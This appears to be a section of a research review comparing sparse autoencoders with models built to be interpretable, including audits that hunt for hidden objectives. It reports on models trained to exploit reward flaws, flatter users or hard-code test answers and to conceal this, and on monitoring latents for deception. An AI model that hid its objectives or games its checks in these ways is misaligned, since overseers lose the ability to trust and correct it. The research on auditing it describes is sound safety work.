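In an audit, investigators look for an unknown concept in the model itself. For a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what to look for. Three teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. Because the successful teams had several advantages at once, the game shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit but not how much they add.

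In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the value of each tool separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one other tool. It made 16 attempts on each model, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

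With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool had another language model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. The SAE tool listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts, after filtering out incoherent results. It helped little with any type of target.

The gain was well above average on at least one model, which opposed AI regulation. Success on that model rose from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 attempts. On models that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding. A more capable agent might make better use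 of the same evidence.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using models trained to hide a fact, such as the user's gender. Descriptions of active latents helped an auditor guess the secret, but starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" worked better.

SAEs are also used to audit commercial models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, includes a section analysing the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, the company trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to find latents that influenced the model's behaviour, including some described as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another part of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes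 an automated system that used latents for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested to monitor transcripts sampled during training.

A developer's decision to use SAEs on a model this important is some evidence that they help, but it doesn't show that they work better than other methods. Looking through active latents to explain strange behaviour is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs for. Monitoring transcripts for deception means detecting a known concept, so a linear probe might do as well or better if suitable examples exist.

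### Why the baselines' wins do not favour redesign

None of these probing studies, steering benchmarks or audits included a model designed for interpretability. The steering test on Steerling-8B comes closest to allowing a comparison, but it used different concepts and combined only two ratings, so its scores can't be compared with AxBench's. Nobody appears to have hidden an objective in a weight-sparse transformer or MoE-X and asked investigators to find it.

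When a linear probe or a prompt beats an SAE on the same ordinary model, the SAE has performed worse despite taking extra computation to train. This isn't evidence for redesigning the model, because the better method also works on an ordinary one. AxBench used only 144 examples per concept to find directions that detect concepts well. If that is enough, there is less reason to train a new model just to make those concepts detectable.

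Researchers could apply the same baselines to a model designed for interpretability, and its readable units might perform worse than those baselines too. In Guide Labs' own test, steering with a concept's vector did not clearly beat prompting. But a linear probe detects information without showing how the model computed it. Even if a probe were better than a weight-sparse transformer's units at detecting which kind of quotation mark opened a string, the transformer could still have a circuit that shows, step by step, how it chooses the closing mark.

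## What the experiments compared, and a test that would decide the question

Nobody appears to have compared a model designed for interpretability to a strong SAE applied to an ordinary model that predicts equally well. The table shows what the main experiments compared. "Tool" means the post-hoc method researchers applied to the ordinary model.

| Designed model | Ordinary model | Tool | Matched on | Measure | Result |
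|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Transformers of up to 40 layers | None | Performance, within 5% of model size | Blind human ratings of neurons | SoLU ahead, about 60% to 35% |
| Wide dense model (chess) | Narrower dense model | SAE with 4,096 latents, one layer | Total parameters, roughly | Coverage of board properties | Wide model ahead, 0.53 to 0.45 |
| MoE-X Small | GPT-2 Small | SAE, one layer | Nothing closely | Detection score | Tie |
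| Monet | Gemma 2 2B | SAEs on MLP outputs | Nothing closely | Removing knowledge of one subject | Unclear |
| MoWE | Dense, 104 million parameters | SAEs with 12,288 latents, every layer | Data and compute per token | Specificity of descriptions | No clear difference |
| Sparse Transformer | Dense, one-eighth as wide | None | Loss | AutoInterp | Sparse Transformer ahead, 0.866 to 0.605 |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | Dense | None | Loss | Edges per circuit | Weight-sparse model ahead, 16 times fewer |
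| Mildly weight-sparse model | GPT-2 Small | Sparse weight decomposition | Nonzero weights, with nearly equal loss | Circuits for four tasks | Tie on two, decomposition more reliable on two |
| Steerling-8B | None | None | Nothing | Coverage by concepts | No comparison |

The largest advantages for designed models, in the Sparse Transformer and weight-sparse rows, are over raw neurons. When the ordinary model did have an SAE, it was often small. The chess test by Yang and colleagues used eight latents per residual stream dimension, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which they describe as standard, in their study of random controls. The MoWE row comes closest to a fair comparison, but it covers only descriptions of units, not circuits.

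Combining scores from separate studies can't reliably replace a direct comparison between SAEs and models designed for interpretability. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about SAE classifiers, which can be compared across papers only if the papers use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

### Putting both costs on one scale

A model designed for interpretability usually needs more training compute to reach a given loss. An SAE doesn't change how an ordinary model is trained, but the model predicts less well when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. Gao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 run this way had the loss expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

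If loss falls with compute $C$ as $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, a rise in loss from $L$ to $L'$ leaves the model performing like one trained with a share

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L'}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

of its compute.

The Sparse Transformer makes a good example, because its team also trained a dense model to about the same loss, 1.47, on the same number of tokens. Leaving out the embedding tables, the Sparse Transformer has 5.7 times as many weights. It therefore costs about 5.7 times as much to train, unless the hardware can skip inactive neurons. Now suppose that SAEs spliced into the dense model raised its loss to 1.55. With $\alpha = 0.06$, the value Guide Labs measured for ordinary next-token models, the share is

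$$\left(\frac{1.47}{1.55}\right)^{1/0.06} \approx 0.41.$$

Bringing the spliced model's loss back to 1.47 would take about $1/0.41 \approx 2.4$ times the compute, if the SAEs' penalty stayed proportionally the same. The SAE route would therefore need less compute than the other route, which takes 5.7 times. The two would need the same amount if the spliced loss were about 1.63. Nobody has published the actual spliced loss for this model, and training the SAEs would take additional compute.

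Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report a newer measurement in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their post-hoc method, which doesn't use an SAE, splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter on each token. They applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Compute recovered |
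|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the compute. The last two rows are the ones that matter for interpretability, since they use only the pieces that a person would have to read. Their figures look similar to the 10% for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 figure covers a single layer of a far larger model.

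The two studies also convert loss into training compute differently. Bushnaq and colleagues find the point in the model's own training run at which it had the same loss. This method tends to give higher percentages, because a model halfway through training usually predicts worse than a smaller run that finished on the same compute, as its learning rate is still high. They warn that comparisons between models assume both used their training compute about equally well.

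The penalty depends just as much on what the reconstruction replaces. Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B with a transcoder, which raised the loss by less than 0.001. The rest of the residual stream bypassed the transcoder, whereas the GPT-4 SAE had to reproduce the whole stream at its layer. A fair measure of the penalty for the post-hoc approach requires a model with reconstructions at every layer at once.

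The compute needed to train models designed for interpretability is also hard to compare across studies. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that weight-sparse models can match the best dense loss with about 8 times less compute when training is limited to repeated passes over 1.3 billion tokens, counting only operations on nonzero weights. OpenAI estimates that its own much sparser models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones. The two studies differ in many ways besides how they count compute, but anyone reporting compute should give both the number of operations and the hours of chip time.

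The conversion also treats the SAE as a replacement for the model, which it usually isn't. When researchers only read the latents, the original model performs as well as before, and the extra compute goes to training and running the SAE. The 10% for GPT-4 then describes how much the explanation misses. A weight-sparse model, by contrast, needs extra compute in training and again on every query. Finally, the conversion averages over all text. A spliced model and a smaller model can have the same loss but fail on different things, so an SAE might lose the rare subject that an investigator cares about.

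### The models and the tools

The test should compare an ordinary transformer with one designed for interpretability, both trained on the same data to the same loss. Weight sparsity and sparse activations constrain different things, so each design needs its own comparison with an ordinary transformer. Researchers should repeat each comparison at three or more model sizes, with several random seeds at each size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) shows that part of this is practical. It compares dense and weight-sparse versions of a transformer with about 416 million parameters on a task from the proof language Lean, using three seeds and five levels of sparsity. However, its sparsest version keeps 1 weight in 10, while OpenAI's sparsest models keep 1 in 1,000.

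When both models are trained to the same loss, the designed model will usually need more compute. A fair rule is to let the team working on the ordinary model use the difference on interpretability tools. If the designed model takes five times as much compute, that team may use up to four times the ordinary model's training compute on dictionaries. The comparison should also count labelling, which matters for a model like Steerling-8B, whose developers labelled 1.5 trillion tokens.

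The ordinary model should have both an SAE and a transcoder at every layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons rank the two methods differently, so choosing only one in advance could decide the outcome. Attention needs its own method, since neither tool explains why a head attends to a particular token.

A poorly trained SAE would make the test worthless, and explained variance can hide the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in a middle layer, because a few activations are enormous. An SAE can reproduce that direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. Their SAEs missed a third of it, but this is a tiny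 part of the total:

$$0.33 \times 0.0011 \approx 0.0004.$$

The reported explained variance was therefore 99.96%.

To correct this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Circuit methods often pick latents by importance, so without this correction the ordinary model's circuits could include many artefacts of a single training run.

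The test should also include two alternatives that take less compute. One is the ordinary model's own neurons, with all but the most active set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these neurons do at least as well as transcoder latents on standard probing tasks but miss finer concepts. When they looked for units that detect specific two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best latent contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases. The example that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did, even though the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. In a Gemma 4 mixture of experts, neurons succeeded in 20.1% of cases. The test should therefore check what a unit responds to most strongly, not just how well it separates two sets of examples.

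The other option is to make a finished model sparser by training it further. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* leaves open whether sparsity from the start of training would produce different or simpler circuits. The test could answer that question by including both models trained to be sparse from the start and models made sparse afterward.

### The measurements

A test of how readable the units are should use the same explaining model, judge, passages and range of activation strengths for both models. It also needs a larger sample than usual. With 100 neurons, the Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp score had a margin of error of about 0.045. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 2,000 units, 20 times as many, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Some of these units should be chosen from those that contribute most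 to the activations, because a purely random sample can miss them.

Both models also need random controls. The partly frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues introduced can serve for the ordinary model. The designed model needs equivalents, such as a copy trained with its neurons' input weights frozen. If $s$ is a model's score and $s_0$ its control's score, the comparison should use

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

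If SAE latents score 0.90 with a control at 0.70, and designed neurons score 0.87 with a control at 0.55, the corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.71. The designed model then scores higher despite its lower raw score. The frozen encoder is the most important control for AutoInterp.

The test should measure computation between units by the number of nodes a circuit needs at a fixed faithfulness. Edge counts should be secondary, since they favour sparse weights. The main difficulty is the SAE's error terms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs after all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, computes their errors on the original input, and then holds those errors fixed, so the output stays the same however poor the SAEs are. The test should either set error terms to their average value, like any other unit outside the circuit, or count each number in them as a node. An error term in Gemma 2 2B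 is a vector of 2,304 numbers, so it would count as 2,304 nodes.

A circuit should also keep working when other parts of the model are partly active. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces that most changed the output. The KL divergence from the original predictions (zero means identical predictions) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, so researchers comparing the two models would have to choose a search strength in advance and use it on both.

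Coverage has to be measured the same way in both models, because a designed model's neurons cover all of its computation by definition, whether or not anyone can read them. One solution is to keep only the units whose descriptions pass the AutoInterp test and set everything else to its average value. This removes the error terms and unreadable latents from the ordinary model, and the unreadable neurons and any side channel from the designed one. Researchers can then convert the resulting losses into compute as above.

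To test prediction, people would study an explanation of some behaviour and then forecast what the model does on new inputs. They shouldn't know which model the explanation describes, so all the explanations must use the same format. A third group should see only examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Much of what a language model does is predictable without looking inside it, so the explanations are useful only if they lead to better forecasts than that group's.

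The last measurement is a search for planted behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method used to plant a behaviour strongly affects how interpretable it is. Its SAE tests use several versions of Gemma 3 1B, trained by different methods to have the same quirks about Italian food and military submarines. Planting each behaviour by only one method could easily favour one model by accident, so researchers should use the same examples and several training methods on both models.

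*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) comes close to this part of the test. It compares a model with a built-in bottleneck to SAEs at all 12 layers of a model fine-tuned on text that includes poisoned examples. The SAEs have 32,768 latents with 48 active, to match the bottleneck's feature count. The match is much closer than in most of the table's rows, but two details would need to change. One in eight of the SAEs' training examples was poisoned, which an auditor could not arrange without already knowing about the poison. Each SAE was also trained on only about 82 million tokens (4,096 per step for 20,000 steps), compared with 500 million in the study of random controls.

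### What would count as an answer

Parity here means that the post-hoc tools do nearly as well as the designed model, or better. The margins in the table are suggestions, but researchers should choose their margins before seeing any results.

| Sense of "interpretable" | Supports parity | Refutes parity | Leaves it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable units | Latents score no more than 0.05 below designed units, after correction for controls | Latents fall short by more than 0.05 | Neither side clearly beats its controls, or the ranking changes with the judge |
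| Readable computation | Latent circuits need at most twice as many nodes, with errors counted | They need more than twice as many, or cannot reach the target faithfulness | Circuits on both sides break down on new inputs |
| Coverage | Running on readable units alone, the ordinary model retains at least half as much compute as the designed one | It retains less than half as much | The ranking changes with the cut-off for a readable unit |
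| Predicting and changing behaviour | People forecast about as well, make edits that work about as cleanly, and find about as many planted behaviours | They do clearly worse with the ordinary model | Neither explanation beats seeing only inputs and outputs |

A result is also undecided if the confidence interval for the difference contains the margin. With a margin of 0.05, for example, the MoWE result is undecided because its interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070.

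The results could differ across the four senses of interpretability, and averaging them would hide the most useful information. If latents matched designed units on readability but needed far larger circuits, an SAE would be good enough for finding out what a model represents but a poor substitute for a redesign for tracing how it reaches an answer. The trend across model sizes matters too. Parity in small models means little if SAEs fall further behind at each larger size. A steadily narrowing gap would favour SAEs even if they did worse at every size tested.

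Part of this test would take little compute to run now, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models from the Sparse Transformer study, with checkpoints at every 10% of training. Anyone could train SAEs and transcoders on the five layers of the loss-matched dense model and score them with the original AutoInterp procedure. They could also use the checkpoints to convert the spliced loss into compute without relying on an exponent from other models. If the dense model's latents scored about as well as the Sparse Transformer's neurons, the Sparse Transformer would lose its main advantage in readability, at least on children's stories. If the latents still scored below 0.7, the case for designing models to be readable would be much stronger.
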